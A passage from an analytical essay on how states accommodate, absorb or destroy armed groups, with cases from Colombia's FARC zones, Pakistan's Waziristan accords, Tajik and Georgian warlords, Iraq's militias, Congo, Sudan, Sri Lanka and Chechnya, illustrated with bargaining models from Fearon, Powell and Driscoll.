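FARC had roughly 18,000 fighters when the talks collapsed, about 10 percent more than when the zone opened in 1998. MercoPress (2008), reporting on the American audit, says FARC then shrank to about 8,000. Meanwhile, the military and police grew from 279,000 in 2000 to 415,000 in 2007. The number of soldiers and police for each guerrilla rose from about 15 during the talks to about 50. Colombian defence ministry figures in Colectivo de Abogados (2011) also show the military and police growing, from 256,500 to 446,638.

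Much of the growth in these totals came after the talks failed, under Álvaro Uribe, whom Colombians elected in 2002 on a promise to fight FARC. But the army's reforms and the American aid began while FARC had its zone, so both sides used the talks to prepare for war.

FARC misjudged which side had gained more strength. Guerrillas told Wilson in 2002 that they were ready to fight the army and did not believe it had improved as much as they had. Had they known how quickly the military balance was shifting against them, they would have had good reason to settle while they still held the zone.

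### Pakistan's accords

Several agreements between Pakistan and militants in Waziristan, the tribal area on its border with Afghanistan, had an effect similar to ceding the territory, though Pakistan never formally did so. International Crisis Group's *Pakistan’s Tribal Areas* (2006) describes three. Each came after the army had taken losses and relied on promises that the government had little means of checking.

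Pakistan's army made the first deal at Shakai, in South Waziristan, in April 2004, after an operation in which 46 soldiers and paramilitaries died. The deal offered militants an amnesty and money if they renounced violence and registered the foreign fighters living among them. Nobody wrote the terms down, and Nek Mohammad, one of the main commanders, soon denied agreeing to register anyone. Within weeks the government was closing markets and bombing suspected hideouts. A missile killed Nek Mohammad in June.

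In February 2005 another commander, Baitullah Mehsud, promised at Sararogha not to attack government forces or shelter al-Qaeda. He did not have to hand over the foreigners he was already sheltering. He went underground, rebuilt his network and later became the first leader of the Pakistani Taliban.

The most detailed agreement was signed at Miranshah, in North Waziristan, on 5 September 2006. The government agreed to stop its operations, free its prisoners, remove new checkpoints, return captured weapons and pay compensation. The militants promised to stop attacking officials and killing opponents, and not to set up a parallel administration or launch attacks across the border. Foreigners who could not leave could stay if they obeyed the law.

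Under the Waziristan Accord, the government could meet most of its commitments immediately, while the militants promised continued good behavior. Long War Journal's *The Taliban breaks the "Waziristan Accord"* (2006) reports that militants murdered two tribesmen within a week. A committee of clerics, elders and officials was supposed to enforce the terms, but militants had killed more than 150 pro-government elders in the area, so the surviving elders had good reason to avoid ruling against them. In its first case, the committee freed most of the ten men arrested after an attack in Afghanistan, citing a lack of evidence.

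International forces reported security incidents up 70 percent in one neighbouring Afghan province and 50 percent in another. Some of that increase probably had other causes, since the insurgency was growing across Afghanistan that year. But the militants were no longer fighting Pakistani troops, and Crisis Group found that they were using the peace to recruit, rearm and expand.

Crisis Group also blamed the government for the failures. In 2004 the army attacked while local officials were still negotiating, and its indiscriminate use of force turned residents against it. In October 2006 an air strike on a religious school in Bajaur, another tribal district, killed 82 people. North Waziristan's militants abandoned their accord in July 2007, after the army stormed the Red Mosque in Islamabad. The authorities revived the accord in February 2008 and extended it to the whole district, according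 to Jamestown Foundation's *Reviving the North Waziristan Peace Accord May Stabilize Tribal Pakistan*.

A deal in Swat, a valley much closer to the capital, followed in February 2009. The provincial government agreed to introduce Islamic courts there and in the surrounding region. In return, the cleric Sufi Muhammad was to persuade the local Taliban, led by his son-in-law, to stop fighting. By April the Taliban had moved into the neighbouring district of Buner, about 100 kilometres from Islamabad. The army launched a major offensive within weeks, and about two million people fled. The army attacked the Pakistani Taliban in South Waziristan that October and moved into North Waziristan in 2014.

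Much of the Pakistani public had supported a deal with the Taliban in Swat. Through years of smaller breaches, many people continued to believe that the militants would be satisfied with one valley, but few still believed it after the Taliban advanced into Buner.

### FARC's camps in 2017

FARC and the Colombian government reached a final peace agreement in November 2016, and the government again set land aside for the guerrillas, this time in 26 small camps, mostly in rural hamlets. The United Nations (2017) reported that about 6,900 FARC members had moved into the camps by March 2017, or roughly 265 per camp.

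The agreement gave FARC 180 days to hand over its weapons. UN observers, the government and FARC jointly monitored the camps and had unlimited access to them. Sixty FARC members could travel anywhere in the country on business connected with the agreement, and ten from each camp could travel within that camp's department, but all had to store their weapons first.

FARC delivered the weapons in batches. An early batch came from 140 members who were joining the monitoring teams. The next was to add about 400 weapons from members leaving the camps for jobs such as clearing mines, and the United Nations Mission in Colombia expected it to bring the total in its containers to 1,000. The process fell behind schedule, and the 180 days ran out at the end of May. The two sides then set new dates (United Nations, 2017). FARC would hand over its members' remaining weapons between 1 and 20 June, and the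 UN would remove the containers by 1 August and clear hidden arms caches by 1 September.

The head of the United Nations Mission in Colombia (2017) announced that the mission had taken all the weapons out of the camps by 15 August. The camps became centres for training and reintegration, and FARC became a political party. A missed deadline did less damage than it had at El Caguán, because everyone could see how many weapons had arrived and what remained to be done.

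### "Total peace"

Some FARC members rejected the 2016 agreement, and others later took up arms again. They and other armed groups moved into areas that FARC had left. Gustavo Petro, who became president in August 2022, tried to negotiate with nearly all of them at once under a policy he called "total peace".

On 31 December 2022, Colombian President Gustavo Petro announced six-month ceasefires with five armed groups. Within days, one of them, the National Liberation Army (ELN), denied agreeing to a ceasefire. In March 2023, Petro ended the ceasefire with the Clan del Golfo, the country's largest criminal organisation, after a wave of attacks that the government blamed on the group.

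The ceasefire with the Central General Staff (EMC), a coalition of FARC dissidents, shows how a group can expand without fighting the state. On 18 May 2023 officials issued an early warning about San Vicente del Caguán, the main town of the old demilitarised zone. The warning also covered residents of a former reintegration camp. *Informe de seguimiento*, a later follow-up, says the EMC had moved into parts of the municipality, where disputes with another group began. On 22 May Petro suspended the ceasefire in that department and several others because the EMC had killed Indigenous teenagers.

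The armed groups had about 15,000 members combined in 2022 and more than 20,000 by 2025, according to estimates based on Colombian security-force intelligence. These figures include unarmed support networks, which are hard to count, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the exact totals.

Misson (2026), in *Se acabó la falsa paz*, notes that the policy led some groups to disarm. But most of the talks produced little, and Petro himself suspended those with the ELN and the EMC, as la diaria's *El presidente colombiano De la Espriella anunció oficialmente el fin de todos* reports.

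Abelardo de la Espriella won the 2026 election promising to end the policy. Less than a month after taking office in August, he closed talks with three groups, saying they had shown no "real and verifiable" will for peace, according to Independent en Español's *Presidente de Colombia pone fin a los diálogos de paz con grupos*. One was an EMC splinter group that had kept negotiating with Petro. Dorado Suaza (2026) reported in *Colombia's de la Espriella ends negotiations with armed groups* that he shut down all the remaining talks on 11 September. Members of armed groups who wanted to stop fighting would have to turn themselves in to the courts.

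### Would the groups have grown anyway?

Defenders of these talks can argue that the groups became stronger for other reasons. *Colombia's human security crisis* (2002) attributes much of FARC's growth in money and military power to its taxes on a rapidly expanding coca crop. FARC had around 16,400 fighters before Pastrana gave it any territory, and its 10 percent growth over the next three years was modest.

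But coca does not fully explain FARC's strength. GAO found that Colombian farmers planted about 15 percent more coca in 2006 than in 2000. FARC was nonetheless shrinking during the second half of that period. Coca money helped FARC grow when the state was weak, but did not prevent its decline once the army could pursue it.

Indepaz's *Cese al fuego ni tanto ni tan poco* (2026) similarly defends Petro's policy, arguing that the two groups that expanded most, the Clan del Golfo and the EMC, did so while the army's main orders were to attack them. This argument is persuasive for the Clan del Golfo, whose ceasefire lasted less than three months, but less so for the EMC, which had ceasefires with the government for parts of 2023 and 2024 and moved into San Vicente during one of them.

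The objection is strongest against claims about how many fighters a group gains. A safe zone may add few fighters and still give a group places to train, hide hostages and meet without fear of an air strike. Wilson's notebook is better evidence of what FARC gained at El Caguán than FARC's membership figures.

### The terms that made a difference

| | El Caguán, 1998 | Miranshah accord, 2006 | FARC camps, 2017 |
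|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 42,000 km² | Much of a tribal district | 26 small camps |
| Who checked | Nobody independent | Local clerics, elders and officials | UN, government and FARC |
| Time limit | Extended repeatedly | No end date | 180 days, overrun by weeks |
| What the group gave up | Nothing at the start | Promises of good behaviour | Weapons, in batches |

The size of the territory matters partly because it affects the other terms. A few observers can watch a camp of 265 people, but they could not have watched an area as large as Switzerland. A small camp also has few civilians to tax or recruit, and hostages are hard to hide there.

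Monitoring helps only if a breach has consequences. Nordic monitors recorded thousands of violations of Sri Lanka's 2002 ceasefire but could not punish any of them. Time limits also help only if they are enforced. In Colombia, President Pastrana had many opportunities to make an extension of FARC's zone depend on a ceasefire or access for prosecutors, and FARC's concession in January 2002 suggests that it would have accepted some conditions to keep the territory.

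Handing over weapons in stages does most to limit what a group can gain by cheating. In a hypothetical example, a group receives benefits worth 10 at each of ten steps and gives up weapons worth 6 to it, for a gain of 4 each time. If it took the benefits at one step and kept that step's weapons, it would gain an extra 6 at once but lose 4 for every remaining step. The group would therefore not benefit from cheating until the ninth step, when only one more remained. If the state instead handed over all the benefits first, as it more or less did at El Caguán, the group could keep all its weapons, worth 60, without losing any benefits.

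The last steps are still a problem, because the state can foresee that the group will be tempted to cheat, so it may stop providing rewards early. The state can avoid this by holding back a reward worth more than 6 until the group hands over its final weapons. Legal status served this purpose in 2017, since FARC's members could get it only after they had handed over their weapons.

The 2017 camps succeeded partly because FARC had by then lost more than half its fighters and had already agreed to disband. In 1998 it would almost certainly have refused small camps with UN inspectors. That refusal would still have given Pastrana useful evidence of FARC's plans, because a group that plans to rearm during a truce has much more reason to reject such terms than one that plans to disarm.

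A group that accepts strict terms also takes a risk. In June 2026, 99 members of the Comandos de Frontera, an armed group on Colombia's southern border, gathered in a small, monitored temporary zone in Putumayo to begin returning to civilian life. President De la Espriella ordered the zone to close by 30 September, according to El Comercio's *De la Espriella desmonta la ‘paz total’ de Petro al finalizar diálogos* (2026). When FARC went into its camps, it had an agreement approved by Congress and a UN mission on site. The Comandos were still negotiating, and Colombian law lets the president end a negotiation at that stage. Before gathering their fighters in a place the army can find, other groups now have reason to insist on guarantees that a new president cannot cancel.

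## What happens when armed groups are bought off or absorbed into the state?

Some armed groups join the state's own forces and keep their weapons, which gives them a better guarantee than a monitored camp. Absorption of this kind can mean hiring fighters one by one, putting whole units on the payroll or giving their commanders government posts. It eases the commitment problem for the group, since a commander who still has his men can go back to war if the government cheats him. But the government then has an armed group within its own forces that may not obey it.

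### Installing a president

Georgia and Tajikistan both collapsed into civil war after the Soviet Union broke up, and in both countries warlords chose the president. *Warlord Politics After the Post-Soviet Wars* (Driscoll 2014), a draft of a book based on interviews in both countries, uses a model to explain why they did so even though the president might later get rid of them.

Suppose *n* equally strong warlords are fighting over a state whose wealth is worth *v*. Each loses *c* by fighting, so each can expect *v*/*n* − *c*. They could instead install a civilian as president. If at least *s* of them support him, the capital is calm enough for foreign governments to recognise him, and aid and investment raise the state's wealth to *v*\*. The president decides who gets a share, but the warlords stay armed, and any warlord who dislikes his share can attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability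 *p*. Attempting a coup is therefore worth *pv*\* − *c*.

The president needs only *s* warlords to stay in power. He pays each of them exactly what a coup would be worth, gives the others nothing and keeps the rest. If *k* warlords installed him, each had a chance of *s*/*k* of being among those he pays, so joining was worth

(*s*/*k*)(*pv*\* − *c*)

A warlord joins the state if doing so gets him at least as much as he could get outside it, for example as a smuggler or in a neighbouring country.

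In an invented example, ten warlords fight over wealth of 100 at a cost of 4 each, so each expects to gain 6. Recognition would double the wealth to 200. Each warlord would then have a one-in-ten chance of taking it in a coup, which would be worth 16 to him after the cost of fighting. If the president needs five warlords, he pays them 16 each and keeps 120. All ten still join, because an even chance of getting 16 is worth 8, more than the 6 each expects from fighting. Driscoll calls this a "liquidation lottery".

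If a foreign ally supports the president strongly enough, he may need only three warlords. Each warlord would then expect only 4.8 if all ten joined, so if life outside the state is still worth 6, eight join and two stay out. Foreign support can therefore make a government easier to form but leave more warlords outside it. The settlement may also never start, because a warlord who backs a president while the others keep fighting gets the worst outcome.

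When more warlords have joined the government than the president needs, no single one can bring him down by leaving. They could still overthrow him together, but any warlord who moves against him risks acting alone and losing everything. The president can use this to play them off against each other.

### How the warlords lost their posts

Two militias overthrew Georgia's elected president, Zviad Gamsakhurdia, in January 1992. Tengiz Kitovani led the National Guard, and Jaba Ioseliani, a former bank robber, led the Mkhedrioni. They invited Eduard Shevardnadze, the last Soviet foreign minister, to come home and lead the country. According to Driscoll, Kitovani warned that they would be "dogs on a leash or jailed" within five years, but came to accept that they would do better financially with Shevardnadze than without him.

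Shevardnadze returned that March and joined a four-man presidium in which each member had a veto, according to Country Studies. Kitovani became defence minister, and one of Ioseliani's lieutenants took the interior ministry. A disastrous war in the breakaway region of Abkhazia then damaged Ioseliani's standing, The Independent reported. The authorities arrested Kitovani in January 1995 for alleged illegal armed activity, according to Human Rights Watch. Shevardnadze also revoked the Mkhedrioni's right to carry weapons, although the group still had several thousand fighters, according to *Shevardnadze Disarms Force* in The Moscow Times.

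In August 1995 Shevardnadze survived a car bomb, which most people blamed on Ioseliani and the security chief, Igor Giorgadze. Giorgadze fled to Russia. Mkhedrioni members who now worked for the interior ministry rushed to help arrest their old leader. Ioseliani was in prison by the end of November, so Kitovani's prediction had come true in less than four years.

In Tajikistan, the most powerful warlord, Sangak Safarov, chose Emomali Rahmon, a little-known farm director, as head of state in November 1992. Safarov and another leading commander, Faizali Saidov, died fighting each other the following March. Heathershaw and Mullojonov (2018), in *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*, a study for the British government, think Rahmon might otherwise have answered to them for some time. The model does not account for this kind of luck.

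Both capitals became more violent after the warlords installed their presidents. Young men joined militias in the hope of government jobs, and the militias fought over checkpoints and markets to show that their commanders deserved a place in the government. The prospect of a stronger state increased the number of armed groups, much as ceasefire deals did in India's Northeast.

Rahmon then won the November 1994 election through flagrant fraud and gave his core supporters more of the cabinet. Russia backed him with 15 billion roubles, and the government paid salaries for the first time since independence. Once it was clear which commanders had lost, their men left them within days. The government never had to disarm these militias, because fighters had no reason to stay with a commander who could not get them jobs.

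Some commanders could still force President Rahmon to give them more. In early 1996 Mahmud Khudoiberdiev and another warlord surrounded the capital, and Rahmon gave them both senior posts. Khudoiberdiev rebelled again in August 1997, two months after a peace agreement had brought opposition commanders into the state forces. This time Rahmon had found other warlords to replace him, and the state forces, including some of Khudoiberdiev's former enemies, put down the rebellion.

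### What became of 58 commanders

*Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?* (Driscoll 2009), a draft of a later journal article, traces 97 commanders from Tajikistan's war. Of these, 58 joined the state, 34 in 1992 and 24 under the 1997 peace agreement. By December 2006 only 16 still had security posts. About a quarter of the departures were deaths, and a few were voluntary retirements.

Only three of the characteristics he tested reliably predicted how long a commander lasted.

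| Commander's background | Median years in the state | Median for other commanders |
|---|---|---|
| From areas with strong ties to Uzbekistan | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| From Gorno-Badakhshan, in the Pamir mountains | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Career in the Soviet security services | 11.6 | 6.3 |

Commanders with ties to Uzbekistan had helped found the winning coalition, but they could have helped a foreign government replace Rahmon. The Pamiris had mostly fought for the losing side, but they posed little threat to the capital because they had no foreign patron and their strongholds were remote. After accounting for these differences, Driscoll found that commanders from the winning side were no safer than those from the losing side.

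That last result is the best evidence for the model. Most rulers would remove commanders with ties to a hostile neighbour, but one who rewarded loyalty would have protected the men who put him in power. But the samples are small. Only ten commanders came from the Uzbek-linked areas, and 11 of those who joined had been career Soviet officers.

Shesterinina (2018), in *Author-Critic Forum*, questions whether the warlords foresaw the game Driscoll describes. Of his 300 interviews, 173 were with former combatants, who might have made sense of events only later. The same doubt applies to Kitovani's warning, because Driscoll says the conversation has become the subject of urban legends. The record of who kept his post does not depend on such memories, but it shows only what Rahmon did, not whether the warlords expected it.

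The 1997 agreement also promised the opposition 30 percent of government posts. Heathershaw and Mullojonov say the government never met this quota, yet the war did not resume. Many opposition commanders had made separate deals that let them keep their men, local power or smuggling routes. The opposition's political leaders could not restart the war without these commanders.

### The Sons of Iraq

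In Iraq, the United States paid insurgents to change sides and left the Iraqi government to decide what to do with them afterwards. In late 2006 Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar province turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. American officers then recruited similar groups elsewhere, many with former insurgents among them. They paid each man about $300 a month to guard his own neighbourhood. By 2008 these groups, known as the Sons of Iraq, had about 100,000 members.

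Violence fell steeply in 2007, but that was also the year of the "surge", when the United States sent about 30,000 more troops and moved many of them out of large bases. In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012) tried to separate the effect of the surge from that of the Sons of Iraq. They used declassified military records of violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers, most of whom had served in the areas concerned. The Sons of Iraq started work at different times in different areas, so Biddle and colleagues could compare the trend in violence before and after the start date in each of 38 areas.

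In 24 of the 38 areas, violence fell faster after the local group joined the Sons of Iraq than before. If the surge alone had been enough, the group's joining should have made little difference. But tribes in Anbar had tried to break with al-Qaeda several times before the surge and failed, because too few American troops were there to protect them. Biddle and colleagues concluded that both the surge and the Sons of Iraq were necessary for violence to fall as fast and as widely as it did.

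The comparison within each area is useful because it accounts for places that were already becoming calmer. But fighters chose when to change sides, and they may have done so just as al-Qaeda was losing its hold on the area. The claim that the surge was necessary rests largely on a few earlier failures and the judgement of officers who took part in the surge. The study makes a good case that the payments helped, but a weaker one that they would have failed without the extra troops.

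The Iraqi government began taking over the payments in October 2008. It promised to give about 20 percent of the men places in the army and police, and the rest civilian jobs. According to US Defense Department figures, by July 2010 it had offered jobs to about 41,000 of 94,000 men. Only about 9,000 had joined the security forces, roughly half the promised number, and many of the civilian jobs were temporary or menial. The government also arrested some of the movement's leaders, while al-Qaeda killed others.

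Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, who led a mainly Shia coalition, had little reason to keep the promise. The Sons of Iraq were small local groups without a joint command, and the Americans who had backed them were leaving. Many could not return to the insurgency because al-Qaeda regarded them as traitors. Some did rejoin al-Qaeda, and in 2014 its successor, Islamic State, captured much of the area they had once guarded. The broken promise probably made that easier, but so did the war in Syria and Maliki's repression of Sunni protests.

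### The Popular Mobilization Forces

Maliki's government treated Shia militias very differently. After Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, Iraq's leading Shia cleric, Ali al-Sistani, called on citizens to join the security forces. Many volunteers instead joined militias, several of which Iran had supported for years. The government brought the militias together as the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF). A November 2016 law made the PMF part of the armed forces, under the prime minister.

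The 2023 budget gave the PMF some $2.7 billion and provided for about 238,000 personnel, nearly twice as many as before. The state pays the salaries, but the main factions kept their own commanders and have a large say in who gets the jobs. Like Hezbollah, they also have allies in parliament and government. In 2019 another prime minister, Adel Abdul-Mahdi, ordered the factions to give up their separate names and close their offices by the end of July, but the order had little effect.

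The government could therefore pay a faction's fighters without controlling whom they fought. In January 2024 a drone attack by Iran-backed Iraqi militias killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Washington mainly blamed Kataib Hezbollah, which has brigades in the PMF and also operates outside it. The Iraqi government condemned the attack, but American air strikes and the risk of more gave the militias their reason to stop.

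In August 2025 the Iraqi government withdrew a bill to reorganise the Popular Mobilisation Forces (PMF). The United States had opposed the bill on the grounds that it would entrench Iran's influence. That December the leaders of several factions said that only the state should have weapons, but Kataib Hezbollah refused to discuss its own weapons until foreign troops had left. Faction leaders who already hold public office can accept the principle at little risk, since their men, as members of the PMF, could keep their rifles.

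### Two armies within an army

The Democratic Republic of Congo absorbed the National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP), a Tutsi-led rebel group in the east, in early 2009. Rwanda, which had supported the CNDP, arrested its leader, Laurent Nkunda, as part of a deal with Congo. Bosco Ntaganda, whom the International Criminal Court wanted for war crimes, took over the group, brought several thousand fighters into the army and became a general.

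The fighters refused to serve outside the eastern provinces of North and South Kivu. United Nations investigators found that former CNDP officers kept hidden weapons and a parallel chain of command, and made money from minerals and illegal taxes. The army paid them but had little control over them.

In early 2012 the government tried to move some of these officers out of the Kivus, and foreign governments pressed it to arrest Ntaganda. In April the officers mutinied. They called their new movement M23, after the agreement of 23 March 2009, which they accused the government of breaking. In November M23 captured Goma, the largest city in the east. UN investigators reported that Rwanda was supplying the group with weapons and recruits, which Rwanda denied.

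M23 lost the war a year later, after donors had cut aid to Rwanda and the UN had sent a brigade with orders to attack armed groups. But the defeat did not permanently end Rwanda's support for the group. M23 began fighting again in late 2021, again with Rwandan help according to the UN, and recaptured Goma in January 2025.

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were much larger. President Omar al-Bashir's government formed them in 2013, largely from the Janjaweed, Arab militias that had fought rebels in Darfur with extreme brutality. Bashir also wanted a force that could protect him from his own army. A January 2017 law made the RSF an official force, but their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, still ran them with his family.

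Dagalo had money of his own. His forces took over gold mines at Jebel Amer, in Darfur, in 2017, and his family's company traded the gold. He also earned money by sending fighters to Yemen for the coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In April 2019 he joined the army in overthrowing Bashir. The army and his forces took power together again in a coup in October 2021.

A plan for a return to civilian rule, signed in December 2022, required the RSF to merge with the army. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, while Dagalo wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command the combined force in the meantime. On 15 April 2023 the army and the RSF began fighting in the capital, Khartoum. The army drove the RSF out of the city in early 2025, but that October the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major base in Darfur. The UAE denies arming the RSF,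 but UN investigators have called the allegations credible.

### Why some absorbed groups stay powerful

| Group | How it entered | Who controlled pay and promotion | Own revenue or patron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajik commanders | Many small units, often whole | Increasingly the president | Smuggling; some had Uzbekistan | President removed most of them |
| Sons of Iraq | Small local groups; few men got security posts | The United States, then Iraq | No patron once the Americans left | Government dropped most of them |
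| Popular Mobilization Forces | Whole brigades | The state paid; factions kept commanders | Businesses; Iran | Legal but largely autonomous |
| CNDP | Whole units | Its own officers, in practice | Minerals and taxes; Rwanda | Mutiny in 2012 |
| Rapid Support Forces | One whole force | The Dagalo family | Gold; foreign payments | War from 2023 |

Breaking up units makes mutiny harder, because soldiers who serve among strangers far from home cannot easily follow their old commander. But many Tajik militias, usually of 40 to 100 men, joined intact, and Rahmon still removed most of their leaders. In the 2009 version of Driscoll's model, warlords differ in strength, and a president needs the support of a certain share of all armed strength. He can dismiss a warlord only if the others still provide that share. If he needs 70 percent, he cannot dismiss anyone who has more than 30 percent. A state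 can therefore absorb many small units whole, but a force like the RSF, which had perhaps 100,000 fighters, is too large to dismiss safely.

When a government dismisses an armed group's commander, the soldiers follow whoever controls their pay and promotion. Mkhedrioni members in Georgia's interior ministry turned on Ioseliani because their jobs now depended on Shevardnadze, while fighters in Sudan's RSF stayed with Dagalo because he controlled their jobs. Paying salaries is not enough if the commanders still choose whom to hire and promote, as they do in Iraq's PMF.

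Private revenue lets a commander keep paying his men after the government stops. It protected Dagalo better than it protected Tajik commanders, many of whom smuggled goods through border posts or police districts that President Rahmon could reassign. A foreign patron also makes a group harder to dismiss, but gives the government more reason to want it gone. Rahmon could act against the commanders linked to Uzbekistan because he had other forces to use. Congo's army was too weak in the Kivus to do the same to the CNDP.

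CNDP and the RSF had all of these advantages at once, so we cannot tell from their histories which mattered most. But in both cases, the fighting started when the government tried to end the autonomy it had allowed the group for years. The safest time to break up a unit is when it joins the state's forces, if it will agree, because it has not yet had years of official status to recruit and grow rich.

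If the group is already too strong for that, a slow merger should be less dangerous than a fast one. In Fearon's example from the first section, a rise in a rival's chances from 50 to 60 percent justified an attack despite the losses. With the same discount factor, a rise to 55 percent would not justify any attack. This favours the ten-year merger Dagalo proposed over the army's two-year one, but only if the RSF could not use the time to grow. With his own gold and foreign backers, Dagalo could have ended a ten-year merger stronger than he began it.

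## When does accommodation end with the group's destruction?

A ten-year merger would also have given Sudan's army time to prepare. A truce suits whichever side expects to be stronger by its end. That is often the state, because it can tax, recruit and buy weapons openly, so a tolerated group has to consider how the government is using the time. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the separatists who ran Chechnya after 1996 and the leaders of Russia's Wagner mercenary company all won a reprieve from governments they had humiliated, and all were dead or beaten within eight years.

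### Why a weakening group may fight first

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) found that the mechanism Fearon used to explain early attacks also operates in several kinds of conflict, including coups and long civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose the state is growing stronger relative to the group. To keep the group from fighting now, the state has to offer at least what the group could expect to win today. It can give up everything in dispute this year, but for later years it can credibly promise only what it could not then take by force.

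In an invented example, a state and an armed group dispute territory and revenue worth 1 a year. A benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit now, so the whole future is worth 10. War destroys a tenth of that, leaving 9 for the winner. If the group fights now at even odds, it can expect half of that, or 4.5. If the state's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent next year, the state could then take 7.2 by force, which leaves the group at most 2.8. That is worth 2.52 today, so even with all of this year's 1 added, the state's best believable offer is 3.52, and the group does better to fight. If the state's chance will rise only to 60 percent, the best offer is 5.14 and the truce can hold. The group does better to fight once the state's expected chance of winning next year exceeds about 68 percent.

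A group that sees a large shift coming should therefore fight or settle early. Groups that wait have usually misjudged the shift, as FARC did at El Caguán. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of war, each side usually understands the other's strength quite well. But a truce stops the fighting through which they learned this, so their knowledge goes out of date.

The state need not have planned any of this. Powell (2013), in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, modelled a government that decides in each period how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to disarm it. The government tries to gain a monopoly of force whenever it can make fighting less worthwhile for the opposition. It buys the opposition off if the monopoly would bring little extra economic activity, and tries to defeat the opposition militarily if the monopoly would bring a lot. In this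 model, a government tolerates an armed group only while it cannot weaken the group.

### Sri Lanka, 2002 to 2009

The Tigers had been fighting since 1983 for a separate Tamil state in the north and east. In April 2000 they captured the army's base at Elephant Pass, and in July 2001 they attacked the international airport and destroyed several airliners. The economy shrank that year. Ranil Wickremesinghe became prime minister in December on a promise of peace, and in February 2002 he signed a ceasefire with the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran. The ceasefire left the Tigers armed and in control of their territory.

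The Tigers suspended talks in April 2003. In March 2004 their eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters, complaining that northerners held the top posts. Prabhakaran's forces defeated him within weeks, but the Tigers had lost many of their eastern recruits. Karuna's remaining followers later helped the army.

The Tigers lost money and supplies too. In August 2005 a sniper killed Sri Lanka's foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar, and most governments blamed the Tigers. Canada and the European Union listed them as terrorists in 2006. The listings made it harder to raise money from Tamils abroad, who by outside estimates supplied much of the group's yearly income of $200 million to $300 million. In 2006 and 2007 the navy sank most of the ships that brought in their weapons.

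Mahinda Rajapaksa, who had promised to renegotiate the ceasefire, won the presidency in November 2005 by about 180,000 votes. The Tigers had enforced a boycott in Tamil areas, where most voters would probably have preferred his opponent, Wickremesinghe. Rajapaksa put his brother Gotabaya, a former army officer, in charge of the defence ministry. The army grew from roughly 120,000 soldiers to about 200,000 by 2009.

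In April 2006 a suicide bomber nearly killed the army's commander. That July the Tigers closed a sluice gate that supplied water to thousands of farming families, and the army went on the offensive. It cleared the Tigers from the east within a year. The government formally ended the ceasefire in January 2008, and the army killed Prabhakaran in May 2009.

About 300,000 civilians were trapped with the Tigers at the end. UN staff had counted 7,721 civilian deaths by 13 May, and a UN panel reported in 2011 that as many as 40,000 may have died. The panel found credible allegations that the army had shelled hospitals and areas where it had told civilians to gather, and that the Tigers had shot people who tried to leave.

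Probably no one planned this in 2002. That December, Wickremesinghe's negotiators agreed with the Tigers to explore a federal system, which a government that meant to destroy them would have had little reason to do. The best evidence for a plan is that members of his party claimed during the 2005 campaign to have engineered Karuna's split, but they were answering accusations of weakness and had a reason to exaggerate.

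The evidence of a plan under Rajapaksa is stronger. Officials later said that he had aimed for victory from the start, and the appointments and recruitment are consistent with that. But winners tend to describe their wars as planned, and his government still held talks in Geneva in February and October 2006. The government probably came to believe it could win outright mainly because of its quick success in the east.

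The Tigers' conduct also mattered. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims and realized it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Many Sri Lankans drew a similar conclusion about Prabhakaran from the Tigers' assassinations and child recruitment during the ceasefire.

### Chechnya, 1996 to 1999

Chechen separatists recaptured their capital, Grozny, from the Russian army in August 1996. At the end of the month Alexander Lebed, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, and Aslan Maskhadov, the Chechen chief of staff, signed an accord at Khasavyurt, in neighbouring Dagestan. Russia withdrew its troops, and the two sides put off deciding Chechnya's status until the end of 2001. Maskhadov won the Chechen presidency in January 1997, and in May he and President Boris Yeltsin signed a treaty renouncing force for ever.

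Maskhadov could not make his own commanders keep to the accommodation with Russia. Kidnapping for ransom became a business, and in December 1998 kidnappers beheaded four foreign telephone engineers. In March 1999 gunmen seized Gennady Shpigun, a Russian general and the interior ministry's envoy, from an aircraft at Grozny airport. On 7 August the commanders Shamil Basayev and Khattab led more than a thousand fighters into Dagestan to set up an Islamic state there. Russia could no longer limit itself to a war of constraint, because these men were trying to take Russian territory.

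Vladimir Putin became prime minister two days later. In September, bombs in apartment blocks in Moscow and two other cities killed about 300 people. The government blamed militants from the North Caucasus. Critics have accused Russia's security service, but nobody has proved the accusation. Russian troops entered Chechnya at the end of the month and took Grozny in February 2000. They killed Maskhadov in 2005.

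Sergei Stepashin, whom Putin replaced as prime minister, gave the most direct evidence of planning. He said in January 2000 that the government had begun preparing in March 1999, after Shpigun's kidnapping, to move into Chechnya that August or September, and would have done so even without the apartment bombings. But he described a plan to occupy northern Chechnya as far as the Terek river and create a security zone, not to retake the whole republic. The war was also popular when he spoke, so he had some reason to claim a part in it.

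If he was right, Russia decided to break the truce about two and a half years after signing it, and expanded its aims after the invasion of Dagestan gave it public support. There is no comparable evidence that Russia had already decided this in 1996, when its army was in no condition to return. The war also made the career of Putin, who was little known in August and won the presidency the following March.

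Moscow handed Chechnya to Akhmad Kadyrov, a separatist mufti who had changed sides, and later to his son Ramzan. The Kadyrovs' fighters, many of them former rebels, joined the state's forces but remained loyal to the family, so Moscow did not end up with a monopoly of force in the republic.

### Wagner, June to August 2023

Wagner's case was different because Russia had created the problem itself by using the company in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. Putin said the state had paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion roubles in one year. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered units like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Wagner's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On the night of 23 June his men crossed from Ukraine and took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. One column got within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, and on the way the mutineers shot down several aircraft, killing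 at least ten airmen.

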